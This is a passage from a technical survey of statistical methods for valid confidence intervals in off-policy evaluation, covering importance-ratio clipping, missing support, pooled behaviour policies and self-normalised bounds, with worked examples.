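- A gridworld in which the agent sees only part of the state and the data come from two behaviour policies.

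The UnO experiments used 30 trials. Their plots show bounds on the mean, variance, median and CVaR at different sample sizes, along with distribution bands from about 95,000 trajectories. UnO's bounds had a joint failure rate of 0.05. The existing methods for the mean and variance bound only one property at a time, so for a fair comparison each had a failure rate of 0.0125.

For the mean, UnO's interval was competitive with the clipped interval designed for the mean alone. For the variance, it often needed only a tenth of the data that the earlier variance paper's method did. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the squared mean in the earlier method, which makes its error depend on the square of ρ, while UnO's bounds use only ρ. The bounds on the median narrowed faster than those on the variance and CVaR, which depend more on rare returns.

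The two sides of an interval also improved at different rates. The evaluation policies were close to optimal, so most of their returns were high and the upper bound on the mean started close to the true value. It then improved slowly, because the lower edge of the band was initially zero in many places, and more data changed nothing there until the edge rose above zero.

These tests involved fairly small ratios. In the recommender system, the behaviour policy was an equal mixture of π and a uniformly random policy, so it gave every action at least half the probability that π did, and the ratio for one decision couldn't exceed 2. The diabetes policies were set up similarly, with a finite set of actions. In the earlier variance paper, both tasks effectively involved a single decision. If that was also true here, ρ never exceeded 2 in either task. In the gridworld, ratios could multiply over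 several steps, but they still had a limit. The results are good evidence that bounding the whole distribution works almost as well as bounding only the mean, but much weaker evidence of how wide the intervals become when ratios have no limit.

UnO can also allow for a change in the environment between logging and deployment. If the analyst knows that no point of the return distribution will move by more than some amount, widening the band by that amount on both sides keeps it valid. The analyst needs outside knowledge to set this amount, because logged data alone isn't enough to determine how large an abrupt change might be.

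Chandak and colleagues studied gradual change by simulating a recommender system with five items whose appeal drifted over 1,000 episodes. They tried to bound the return distribution for the next episode. When the drift was fast, the standard band was badly wrong. A version that extrapolated the trend was more accurate, but its band widened as the drift sped up, and its coverage is only approximate.

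## How much width does clipping cost, and how should the threshold be chosen?

With a threshold of c = 10, the interval in the running example stops narrowing at [0.18, 0.58], however much data the analyst collects. The remaining width of 0.4 depends only on the importance ratios, and the returns determine where the interval lies.

To see why, suppose the analyst clips the ratio ρ itself and has unlimited data:

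1. Lower limit = mean of min(ρ, c)G.
2. Upper limit = 1 − mean of min(ρ, c)(1 − G).
3. Upper limit − lower limit = 1 − mean of min(ρ, c), because G and 1 − G add up to 1.
4. Clipping removes the excess of ρ over c, and the mean of ρ is 1 − m, where m is the missing mass. Therefore

width = m + mean excess of ρ over c.

All means are under the behaviour policy β. In the running example, m is 0 and only action B has a ratio above 10. Its excess is 40 and its probability is 0.01, so the width is 0.4. Raising c reduces the excess but has no effect on m. With full support, all the width from clipping comes from the excess.

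When large ratios occur with returns strictly between 0 and 1, clipping the products ρG and ρ(1 − G), as in the previous section, removes less than clipping the ratio itself, so the interval is narrower than the formula gives.

Since the formula doesn't include returns, an analyst can estimate the width for any threshold by averaging min(ρ, c) over a log. For trajectories that repeat the running example's decision five times, a threshold of 1,000 gives a width of 0.49, and a threshold of 100,000 gives 0.18. With 100 million trajectories and the higher threshold, sampling error would add at most about 0.08, for a total width of 0.26. Without clipping, the limit on ρ is 312.5 million, and the final term of the empirical Bernstein inequality would be about 32 on each side.

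### Too little data or too little exploration?

Léon Bottou and colleagues derived the same width formula, multiplied by the largest possible return, in an appendix to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on the search engine Bing. The appendix replaces ratios above the threshold with the threshold. The paper's main method sets them to zero, which widens the interval more. In the running example with c = 10, it gives [0.1, 0.6] instead of [0.18, 0.58].

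Bottou and colleagues report an outer interval, which shows the sampling error in the clipped mean, and an inner interval, which shows how much the clipped part of the ratios could add to that mean, from nothing up to the maximum return. A wide outer interval is a reason to collect more data in the same way. If the inner interval is wide, more of the same data won't help much, and the logging policy should try more of the actions the new policy would take.

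They tested this on the reserves that control which adverts appear in the most prominent position. Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number with a mean of 1, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers used 22 million results pages, logged over five weeks, to estimate the effect of changing all the reserves by a given percentage. The inner intervals widened sharply for changes beyond the range the random multipliers had covered.

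The width formula explains this growth. With the same spread of multipliers and a threshold of 5, clipping would widen the interval by about 0.0035 of the maximum return for an 18% cut in reserves, but by 0.52 for a 50% cut. Bing ran a separate test with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured advert numbers, click numbers and revenue closely matched the estimates.

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) describes this kind of control on the bias as very loose in general. The inner interval allows for the clipped part earning the maximum return, which is unlikely when users rarely click. Bottou and colleagues partly address this by using a separate maximum for each context, such as each search query. Otherwise, the analyst can narrow the inner interval only by assuming more about returns or collecting better data.

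The two intervals are useful for diagnosis, but adding them counts some sampling error twice. In the running example, with 10,000 decisions, c = 10 and a total failure rate of 0.05, the combined upper limit would typically be 0.66, compared with 0.60 from bounding the mean of ρ(1 − G) directly.

### The trade-off

A higher threshold reduces the clipping loss but increases the sampling error. The table shows both effects in the clinic example, where the ratio for drug B is 1/x and V = 0.5. It breaks down the clipped lower bound for 10,000 patients with δ = 0.05, using the true mean and variance of the clipped values.

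| Threshold c | Clipping loss | Variance term | Final term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| 14 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.051 | 0.861 | −0.41 |

The best threshold is about 14, but any threshold between 10 and 20 gives a bound of about 0.44. With a million patients, the best threshold would be about 150.

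This growth is close to a general rule for ratios with finite variance. Let d₂ be the mean of ρ² under β, as before. The excess of ρ over c is never more than ρ²/(4c), so the clipping loss is at most d₂/(4c). The final term of the bound is about 7c ln(2/δ)/(3n). As c rises, the limit on the clipping loss falls and the final term grows. They are equal when c is of order √(n d₂), and both are then of order √(d₂/n), the same as the variance term. Clipping therefore increases the width by at most a constant factor, and the width still halves when n quadruples.

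The rule describes how the threshold should grow, but it can be a poor guide to the best threshold for a particular log. In the running example with 500 decisions, balancing the two terms gives c ≈ 19 and a lower bound of about −0.28, while a threshold of 1 gives a lower bound of 0.06. The formula allows for the worst distribution with a given d₂, but here nearly all of d₂ comes from action B, which is too rare to help at that sample size. The best threshold is about 2 with 2,000 decisions and 50 with 4,000. Clipping is no longer useful at 4,000 because 50 is the largest possible ratio.

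### When the variance is infinite

The same calculation works when only a lower moment is finite. Suppose the mean of ρ^α is M, for some α between 1 and 2. Then:

1. The clipping loss is at most M/c^(α−1).
2. The mean of min(ρ, c)² is at most c^(2−α)M, so the variance of the clipped values is finite.
3. Choosing c of order (nM)^(1/α) makes the clipping loss, the variance term and the final term all of order M^(1/α) n^(−(α−1)/α).

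*Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (2020) proves a general version of the second step, which bounds higher moments of clipped ratios using lower moments of the original ones.

When α = 2, this gives the usual rate of 1/√n. When α = 1.5, the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving the width takes 8 times as much data. When α = 1.1, it takes about 2,000 times as much.

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) states explicit bounds at this rate. Write d_α for the exponentiated Rényi divergence defined earlier, and

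r = (d_α ln(1/δ) / n)^((α−1)/α).

With a suitable threshold, V is at least the clipped average minus 1.75r, and at most the clipped average plus 2.75r. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The upper bound needs an extra r to cover the clipping loss, which can only make the average too low. (The paper prints the exponent in the threshold as (α−1)/α, but the result requires 1/α. The two agree only when α = 2.)

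These bounds require the analyst to know d_α or an upper limit on it. The clipped bounds in the previous two sections are valid for any fixed threshold without this knowledge, and the moments determine only how narrow their intervals can be.

### Could another method do better?

No valid interval can improve on this rate for every distribution with the same moment M. A simple construction shows why:

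1. Suppose a group of trajectories has probability 1/n under β and a ratio of K = (nM)^(1/α). The group adds K^α/n = M to the mean of ρ^α.
2. About 37% of logs contain no trajectory from this group.
3. The group adds K/n to V if its returns are all 1, and nothing if they are all 0. Logs without the group look the same in both cases.
4. A 95% interval can miss each of these two possible values in at most 5% of logs. It must therefore contain both in at least 27% of logs.

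In those logs, the interval is at least K/n wide, which equals M^(1/α) n^(−(α−1)/α). Clipping achieves this rate, apart from constants and the dependence on δ. The argument applies to every method that uses only the log and the known range of the returns. A method that also uses a reliable model of the returns could give a narrower interval.

*Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error of any estimator. It also shows that an estimator that smoothly shrinks large ratios can match this bound under certain conditions.

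The error of the unclipped average can shrink at the same rate in n, so the advantage of clipping is in how the error depends on δ. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, show that the guaranteed error of the unclipped average is proportional to δ^(−1/α). With α = 2, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes that error ten times as large. The width of a clipped interval depends on δ only through ln(2/δ), and the same change makes the interval about 1.5 times as wide.

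Liang and colleagues also construct cases in which the unclipped average really does have errors of this size, so a better proof couldn't remove the problem. (Their theorem gives these errors a probability of at least 1 − δ. It should be δ, because large errors that common would contradict their upper bound.)

### Choosing the threshold from data

The best threshold depends on the distribution of ρG, which the analyst doesn't know. Trying many thresholds on the log and reporting the highest lower bound breaks the guarantee.

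Thomas identifies two places where the proof would fail. If one trajectory's value affects another's threshold, the clipped values are no longer independent. If a trajectory's value affects its own threshold, the mean of Y/c may exceed V/c, because Y and c vary together. More simply, each bound could be too high, and picking the highest makes it more likely that the chosen one is.

Thomas and colleagues avoid this by using a random twentieth of the trajectories to choose the threshold and the other 19/20 to compute the bound. Let n₂ be the number of trajectories in the larger part. They choose the c that maximises

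average of Y − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n₂ ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n₂ − 1)),

where Y = min(ρG, c), and the average and the variance s² come from the smaller part. The formula predicts what the lower bound will be on the larger part. A bad prediction leads to a poor threshold and a low bound, but doesn't affect validity. They require c to be at least 1, because V is never above 1.

They call this scheme ad hoc. Thomas's dissertation later uses a fifth of the data to choose the threshold and leaves open how much would be best.

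In the running example, a twentieth of the log can be too little for choosing the threshold. With 10,000 decisions, the smaller part has 500 and contains four successful Bs on average. In about 9% of logs it contains at most one, and the formula then typically gives a threshold of 10 or less. The resulting lower bound is below about 0.15, whereas c = 50 would have given 0.33. If the smaller part has 2,000 decisions, this happens in roughly one log in a thousand. But the larger part then has only 8,000, so the typical bound with c = 50 falls to 0.31.

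A grid of thresholds avoids splitting the data. The analyst fixes K thresholds in advance, computes a bound for each with a failure rate of δ/K, and reports the highest bound. This is valid because the failure rates add up to δ. In the running example, a grid of 1, 2, 4, ..., 64 gives a bound of about 0.27 from 10,000 decisions. That is worse than a typical split gives, but it avoids the risk of choosing a poor threshold from a small selection sample.

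The analyst can also take the threshold from an older log, or calculate it from the two policies before collecting any data.

Bottou and colleagues use a stronger inequality from Maurer and Pontil that covers a whole family of policies at once, so an analyst can choose a policy from the family and bound it on the same data. But the variance term in this inequality is at least three times as large as the one in the ordinary empirical Bernstein inequality.

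### Clipping for accuracy

Many researchers clip ratios to get a more accurate point estimate rather than a confidence interval. They usually try to minimise the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. Liang and colleagues trace truncated importance sampling to a 2008 paper by Ionides.

Minimising the mean squared error can lead to a very different threshold. In the running example with 500 decisions, it gives c ≈ 40 and reduces the typical error from 0.20 to 0.18. The valid lower bound at that threshold is about −0.70, compared with 0.06 at c = 1. The estimate at c ≈ 40 is also biased, with a mean of 0.42 instead of 0.5. If the analyst keeps this threshold as the log grows, a textbook interval around the estimate will narrow towards the wrong value.

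*Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) deals with this bias by letting the threshold grow. It studies a single long trajectory in an environment where the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Its method needs the ratio of the two policies' long-run visit frequencies in each state instead of the product of all the action ratios.

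This ratio can also be unbounded. In one of their examples, the state is the length of a queue and the evaluation policy makes customers arrive faster. Suppose it raises the load (the arrival rate divided by the service rate) from 0.5 to 0.8. In a standard queue model, each extra customer in the queue multiplies the ratio by 1.6 and halves the state's probability under β. Since 1.6² × 0.5 is more than 1, the variance of the ratio is infinite. If the load rises only to 0.6, the ratio is still unbounded but its variance is finite.

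Mehrabi and Wager assume that the chance of a state ratio above y falls at least as fast as y^(−α). They clip the ratios and combine them with a model of future rewards. For α between 1 and 2 and a trajectory of length T, a threshold of order T^(1/α) gives a typical error of order T^(−(α−1)/α), if the estimates of the ratios and future rewards are accurate enough. This is the rate found above, with T in place of the number of trajectories n, and it matches an earlier lower bound for environments where the influence of the starting state fades over time.

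When α is above 2, the bias becomes negligible compared with the sampling error, and the estimate is approximately normal for large T. This allows an approximate confidence interval, but its coverage is not guaranteed at any particular T. The method still assumes that the action ratio at each step is bounded.

### Clipping for learning and training

A program searching for the best policy tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two policies and 1,000 people. The logged data cover the better policy well and the worse one poorly, so the worse policy's estimate is noisier, and the program picks that policy 36.5% of the time.

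Their method predicts rewards with a model and corrects the predictions with weighted outcomes from the log. When a weight exceeds a threshold, the method drops the correction and relies on the model. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error for each policy, which makes it practical to adjust the threshold during the search. They also bound how far the chosen policy's value can fall below the best available one. But this bound doesn't give an interval for the chosen policy's value, and their analysis assumes bounded importance ratios.

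*Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) notes that, with non-negative rewards, importance-weighted averages can be far too high but are rarely far too low. It therefore penalises only possible overestimates and advises against using two-sided inequalities for such averages.

Training algorithms clip ratios to keep each update small. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used, commonly clips the ratio of each action to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an action's ratio has left this range in the direction that seems to improve the policy, moving it further doesn't increase PPO's objective. PPO multiplies the ratio by an estimate of how much better the action was than average. This estimate can be negative, so the one-sided argument for clipped bounds doesn't apply. The ratio for a whole trajectory can also be very large despite the clipping.

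## What can be concluded when some actions were never possible?

Even with unlimited data, the clipped interval is at least as wide as the missing mass m. If β never plays B in the running example, m is 0.5. The interval's lower and upper bounds are both still valid.

### Both bounds stay valid

Missing support lowers the mean of the importance-weighted return ρG to V − mg, where g is π's average return on the missing trajectories. Thomas and colleagues showed that a lower bound on this mean is still a lower bound on V. This amounts to assigning every missing trajectory a return of 0, the lowest possible.

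The published proof of the upper bound relies on the mean of ρ being exactly 1, which is false when support is missing. But the bound itself survives, as a short derivation shows:

1. The mean of ρ is 1 − m.
2. The mean of ρG is V − mg.
3. Subtracting line 2 from line 1, the mean of ρ(1 − G) is 1 − V − m(1 − g).
4. Therefore 1 − mean of ρ(1 − G) = V + m(1 − g), which is at least V because g is at most 1.

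The upper bound counts missing trajectories as earning the best possible return. Clipping only raises this bound, so the clipped bound is also valid.

This works because the shift ξ equals the maximum return. For a general ξ, the shifted estimate converges to V + m(ξ − g), as if every missing trajectory had returned ξ. In the running example without B, g is 0.8, so ξ = 0.5 gives 0.35. An upper bound from this estimate would eventually exclude the true value of 0.5. An analyst who chooses ξ only to reduce variance could easily make this mistake, because any ξ is safe for unclipped returns when support holds.

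With the correct shifts, the limits in the example are 0.1 and 0.6. Every ratio is 0.5, so there is nothing to clip. A 95% interval typically runs from 0.094 to 0.606 with 10,000 logged decisions and from 0.099 to 0.601 with a million, so the extra data barely narrow it.

No method can do better without further assumptions. The value of π would be 0.1 if B always failed and 0.6 if B always succeeded, but β never plays B, so the logs have the same distribution in both cases. A 95% interval must therefore contain both values in at least 90% of logs. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) argues that bounds of this kind are the correct answer when support is missing, and that people misread them as a sign of a weak method.

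If β is deterministic, the interval for any other policy contains β's value. The ratio ρ can't exceed 1, so the mean of ρG is at most the mean of G, and the mean of ρ(1 − G) is at most the mean of 1 − G. In the example, β's value is 0.2, which lies between 0.1 and 0.6. We therefore can't conclude from a deterministic policy's log alone that any other policy is better or worse.

For long trajectories, weighting each reward separately can reduce the width without any new assumption about the untried actions. The missing mass counts a whole trajectory as unknown even if π's first untried action comes near the end, while separate weighting keeps the rewards from before that action. Suppose G is the average of 20 rewards between 0 and 1, and π takes an untried action at step 11 with probability 0.5 but at no other step. The last ten rewards are then unknown half the time, so the width is 0.25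 instead of 0.5.

### Can the support condition be removed?

Chandak and colleagues write in the UnO appendix that the absolute continuity assumption can "in some cases be removed", citing an argument by Thomas and colleagues that covers only lower bounds on the mean. The derivation above extends that argument to upper bounds. The same steps work for UnO's bands on the whole distribution of returns if the analyst builds the upper edge correctly.

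In the example without B, the true probability of a zero return is 0.5. The lower limit is 0.4, and the upper limit, 1 minus the mean of ρ × 1{G > 0}, is 0.9. An upper confidence bound placed directly on the mean of ρ × 1{G ≤ 0} would instead be close to 0.4, which is too low.

The remark is right about validity, but it doesn't apply to UnO's other guarantees, because the estimated distribution no longer converges to the true distribution and the confidence band never shrinks to it.

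### Manski's bounds

Economists and statisticians used similar intervals long before researchers in off-policy evaluation did. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) traces them to independent work by Robins (1989) and Manski (1990), who bounded a treatment's average effect by replacing each unobserved outcome with its worst and best possible values.

Those bounds make no assumption about how people came to be treated. Each person's outcome is unobserved either with treatment or without it, so for outcomes between 0 and 1 the interval always has a width of 1 and contains zero, which means it can't show whether a treatment helps or harms.

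Susmann and colleagues get narrower bounds by assuming that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. The outcomes of treated people can then be used to estimate how similar untreated people would have done with treatment, and worst-case outcomes are assumed only for people who could never have received one of the two options. If 5% of people could never have received the treatment and everyone could have gone without it, the width is 0.05. A log with correctly recorded action probabilities satisfies this assumption by design, which is why the off-policy interval has width m rather than 1.

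The analyst can also treat people with very small treatment probabilities as if they had no support. This widens the worst-case part but removes the largest weights, much like setting large ratios to zero.

The best cut-off depends on the data, so Susmann and colleagues compute intervals for a grid of settings and correct for choosing the narrowest. With 162 settings, this correction raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 2.1, whereas dividing the failure rate equally among the settings would raise it to about 3.6. The correction is small because neighbouring settings give nearly the same estimate. The intervals are approximate because their coverage is guaranteed only in the limit as the sample grows.

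According to a proposition in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), drawing stronger conclusions than such bounds give requires either an assumption that links untried actions to tried ones or data from a policy that tries them.

### Pooling several behaviour policies

Sometimes the missing actions are in another log. Suppose half of the decisions come from a policy that always plays A and half from one that always plays B. If the analyst divides by the probability that the acting policy gave to the chosen action, every ratio is 0.5. The mean weighted returns are 0.1 in one half and 0.4 in the other, so the overall average is 0.25, even though the combined log has plenty of data on both actions.

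Multiple importance sampling fixes this by treating the combined log as if one mixed policy had produced it. The ratio becomes

ρ = Pπ(h) / Σ wⱼ Pⱼ(h),

where Pⱼ(h) is the probability of the trajectory under behaviour policy j and wⱼ is that policy's share of the log. In the example, the mixture plays each action half the time, just as π does. Every ratio is 1 and the overall mean is 0.5, the correct value.

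As Chandak and colleagues point out, using the pooled ratio requires only that the behaviour policies' supports together cover π, but the analyst must know the policies in full. The logged probabilities are no longer enough, because the pooled ratio also depends on the probabilities that every other policy would have given to the same actions.

The combined support of the logging policies has to cover whole trajectories, not just each action separately. If one policy always plays A and the other always plays B, neither plays A and then B. For a π that plays each action with probability 1/2 at every step, the logged data would miss half of all two-step trajectories and about 94% of five-step ones.

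Pooling also changes which clipped bounds are valid. In the example, the weighted returns from the B half have a mean of 0.8, which is above V, and only the average over the whole log equals V. The theorem with a separate threshold for each trajectory no longer applies, because it requires each trajectory's weighted return to have a mean of at most V. The bound with a single threshold for the whole log is still valid.

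Including even a small share of data from π itself guarantees support and puts a known limit on the pooled ratio. If that share is a tenth, the denominator is at least a tenth of Pπ(h), so the ratio can't exceed 10, however long the trajectories are. In the advert simulation, a sixth of the final data came from the new policy, so pooled ratios couldn't have exceeded 6.

### When β does more than π

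The UnO appendix also mentions a method for policies with unequal supports, from *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016). The method is for cases where β covers everything relevant that π can do but also produces trajectories that π never would, so it does not address actions that π takes and β never does.

Those extra trajectories have a ratio of zero, so they add noise but no bias. Let q be the probability that β produces a trajectory that π could also produce, and let k be the number of such trajectories among the n in the log. Ordinary importance sampling sums ρG and divides by n. Thomas and Brunskill average ρG over the k trajectories and multiply by q. The two estimates agree when k/n equals q, so their estimator removes the error that comes from drawing too many or too few of these trajectories by chance.

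It also narrows confidence intervals. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is multiplied by about √q, so it halves when q is a quarter. A test of that case used a simulated diabetes patient. The data came from days when the patient's insulin settings were drawn from a wide range, and the policy being evaluated was restricted to the top quarter of one setting's range. The 90% intervals were much tighter than those from ordinary importance sampling at every sample size.

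The estimator is unbiased only when the log contains at least one relevant trajectory, and the analyst must know q. Knowing q is easy for a single random choice of insulin settings, but over many steps q generally depends on how the environment responds, which the analyst doesn't know. If π takes actions that β never does, the estimator doesn't reduce the gap at all.

### Assuming that similar people respond similarly

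Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, narrow the worst case by assuming that, for each action, the expected outcomes of two people differ by at most L times the distance between their recorded characteristics. This is called a Lipschitz condition.

In the clinic example, suppose β never gives drug B to patients with severity above 0.8, π gives it to everyone, and B works for 70% of patients at every severity up to 0.8. Without a smoothness assumption, the sickest fifth adds 0.2 to the width. With L = 1, the success rate at severity 0.9 must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, because it can differ by at most 0.1 from the 70% rate at severity 0.8. Applying the same limit across the sickest fifth reduces the group's contribution to the width from 0.2 to 0.04.

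With many characteristics, each supported person puts a limit on each unsupported one, and the limits among unsupported people could matter too. Khan and colleagues prove that they don't. A chain of steps through other unsupported people is never shorter than the direct route, so it can't give a tighter limit. The lower limit for a person is therefore the highest value of

(predicted outcome of a supported person) − L × (distance to that person),

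and the upper limit is the mirror image. This avoids solving a huge optimisation problem.

They tested the method on visits to Yahoo's front page, where the featured article was chosen uniformly at random. They simulated a more selective behaviour policy by keeping 10,086 of 16,628 visits from one hour of data. Under this policy, users with a low score on one feature saw articles from the better half only. The new policies could show any article to some of those users, which left between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits without support.

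With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% narrower than the worst-case intervals for the largest gap and 91.5% narrower for the smallest. A model that predicted the missing clicks gave values that were too high. For larger L, the intervals overlapped the 95% interval from the fully random data, which is encouraging but not a strict test.

A second experiment measured how often the intervals contained the true value or missed it by at most 0.01. It used a classification dataset with eight features and a behaviour policy that never took actions with less than 5% probability under π.

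| Assumption | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| L = 2 | 59.7% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| L = 5 | 70.6% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| Outcomes between 0 and 1 only | 75.0% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

The last row involves no smoothness assumption, and its only assumption is true by construction, yet it reaches only 75% with 1,000 decisions because these intervals estimate the limits without adding a margin for sampling error. The clipped bounds supply that margin for the worst-case interval. Khan and colleagues leave the margin for the smoothness-based interval to future work.

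The collapse in the first two rows is useful in practice. As the sample grows, the fitted outcomes change too quickly for a small L, so the method returns no interval, which counts as a failure here. The data can therefore reject an L that is too small where support exists, but they can't show that the same L holds where support is missing.

The method also converges slowly when there are many characteristics. Its typical error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the sample size and d is the number of characteristics, and no estimator can do much better under this assumption. With eight characteristics, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

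### Restricting the policy or extrapolating rewards

Sachdeva and colleagues study an analyst who is searching for a good policy and can avoid the gaps in support. They prove that a search using plain importance weighting can select a policy that falls short of the best available one by the reward range times the largest missing mass among the candidates. They also compare three remedies.

The simplest option is to forbid actions that β never takes and rescale the remaining probabilities. This reduces the missing mass to zero but changes the policy. In the running example, π would always play A and have a value of 0.2, which gives no information about B. The deployed system also has to look up β's probabilities at every decision to know which actions to forbid.

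A second remedy is to predict the rewards of the unsupported actions. The lower bound already does this by assuming the worst reward for all of them. A regression model can do better, and the bias is then the model's prediction error on those actions, averaged under π. Doubly robust estimators, which combine a reward model with importance weights, extrapolate in this way automatically. Such extrapolation assumes that a model fitted to the tried actions also predicts the rewards of the untried ones.

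The third remedy restricts the search to policies whose missing mass, estimated as 1 minus the average ratio, is at most some limit κ. It needs only the logged probabilities, not a reward model. It also suits interval estimation, because κ limits the part of the interval's width that more data can't remove.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared the remedies on an image-classification task and a credit-card fraud dataset, with up to about 80% of actions unsupported. Forbidding actions performed poorly and gained the least from extra data. Doubly robust estimation and policy restriction both did well. Hiding some of the reward model's inputs made the doubly robust results much worse but didn't affect policy restriction, because it doesn't use a reward model. They recommend policy restriction for most practical uses.

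Choosing κ still requires a guess about the rewards of untried actions. They assume that actions β never takes earn about as much as the ones it takes most rarely. With 81% of image labels unsupported, this led to a policy with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 85.2% when κ was chosen using the true rewards and 83.5% when untried actions were treated as worthless. The guess is plausible when β avoids actions because they are bad. It would fail in the running example's version of the problem, where the missing action is the best one. The experiments measure how good the chosen policies are, not whether confidence intervals for their values have the right coverage.

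### Using earlier observations

An action that is impossible now may have looked possible an hour ago. Suppose a hospital never gives a drug to patients whose blood pressure is above some limit. Among patients who had the same readings an hour earlier, some will have since crossed the limit, but some of those who haven't will receive the drug.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) builds importance ratios from these earlier observations. Each ratio divides π's average probability of taking the action, given the earlier observations, by β's. Support then has to hold only for the earlier observations, which is a weaker requirement.

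The patients who received the drug still differ from those who couldn't, so the method adds a reward model to account for current readings. Its main assumption is that, among patients with the same earlier readings and the same action, the model's error doesn't depend on the current readings. The model can be wrong about how well the drug works overall, as long as it is right about how the effect changes when a patient crosses the limit. This matters most above the limit, but no one in the log received the drug there, so the data can't be used to check it.

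In simulations with 1,000 logged decisions and five actions, Tamano increased the share of cases in which β could take only one action. Coverage became unstable and fell for ordinary importance sampling, a reward model and a doubly robust estimator, but stayed near 95% for DOLCE. The default simulation guaranteed support for the earlier observations and had no interaction between earlier and current observations, which made the main assumption easier to satisfy.

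A test on 16,043 intensive-care stays is less informative. The action was whether to give a drug that raises blood pressure, and the reward was adequate pressure one hour later. All four methods gave estimates of about 0.95 for the value of a rule-based policy, but the true value is unknown. The importance weights were also fairly even, with an effective sample size of about 13,700, so there is little sign of a serious gap in support.

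### Changing the question or collecting new data

An analyst can also report only what can be estimated from the log. In medicine, the usual response to missing support is to estimate the effect among patients who could have received either treatment. Susmann and colleagues object that this abandons the original question, and that the remaining group can be hard to describe when membership depends on many characteristics. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) treats the two groups separately, using the data for the supported patients and a mechanistic model of the treatment for the others. Readers can then see how much of the answer depends on the model.

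Comparing two policies can be easier than evaluating either one. Suppose both play B, which β never tried, half the time. The rest of the time, one plays A and the other plays a third action, both of which β tried. B contributes the same unknown amount to both values, so it cancels from the difference. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, uses this to compare policies that choose software tools for an AI agent. In all five runs with missing support, the difference could be estimated for a version of the new policy that fell back on the baseline's behaviour, but the sampling bounds were still too wide to certify an improvement. Li studies single decisions. Over longer trajectories, a shared action cancels only if both policies reach it equally often and behave identically afterwards.

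If someone can safely try the missing action, a small experiment may be more useful than any of these assumptions. In the running example, a log of a million As already determines A's contribution to V almost exactly. The remaining uncertainty is in B's contribution, which is half its success rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 40 trials of B would typically give a 95% lower bound on V near 0.4, twice β.

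## Which other methods give valid intervals without a known limit on the ratios?

Clipping needs no limit on the importance ratio ρ because the importance-weighted return ρG is never negative and its mean never exceeds V. Several other methods rely on the same two facts but handle large values differently, and some get much better bounds from the same log. Other methods need a limit, or have guarantees that hold only approximately.

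### Dividing by the sum of the ratios

The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of ρ instead of by n. This makes it a weighted average of the logged returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1. If a log of 100 decisions in the running example contains two Bs, both successful, the self-normalised estimate is about 0.74 and the ordinary estimate is about 1.1.

Dividing by a random sum biases the estimate and makes every term depend on every other, so Hoeffding's inequality and empirical Bernstein don't apply. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a lower bound that handles both problems. With probability at least 1 − δ,

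V ≥ B × (self-normalised estimate − ε) − √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin ε depends on how much the estimate would change if one of the logged actions were drawn again from β. It is small when no single decision has a large share of the total weight. The factor B, between 0 and 1, corrects for the bias, and the last term accounts for random variation in which people appear in the log. The analyst finds ε and B by simulation, repeatedly drawing new actions from β for the logged observations. This doesn't require a maximum ratio, but it requires the whole behaviour policy, not just the logged probabilities.

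The theorem holds at finite sample sizes, for single decisions in which exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Classification tasks have this form. (The original proof contained a mistake in the bias term. The corrected version left the experimental results unchanged.)

B also corrects the estimate when support is missing. In Thomas's example with two outcomes, the self-normalised estimate converges to 1 although V is 0.5. Every ratio there is 0.5, so B is close to 0.5 and the bound converges to the right value. But B can make the bound useless. If π is deterministic and β could always have chosen another action, there is a tiny chance that every ratio is 0. That chance makes the average that defines B infinite, so B is exactly 0, although a simulation would almost never show this.

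Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the bound on a synthetic problem with 10,000 decisions and an effective sample size of 655. It never exceeded the true value in 100 repetitions, and for δ up to 0.1 it was considerably tighter than three other finite-sample bounds. They also used the bounds to choose among three policies from 5,000 decisions. Choosing the policy with the highest self-normalised bound gave an average reward of 1.000, the best possible, while choosing with a bound based on smoothed ratios gave 0.710.

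That second bound was a weak baseline because its formula subtracts a bias term that a lower bound doesn't need when smoothing can only lower the mean.

### Betting against a candidate value

Another approach tests each possible value of V separately. Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that some candidate value v is too low. After each trajectory, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

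1 + λ(ρG − v),

where λ is the size of the bet. If v is the true value and support holds, ρG has a mean of v, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain. If the true value is higher than v, the average multiplier is above 1.

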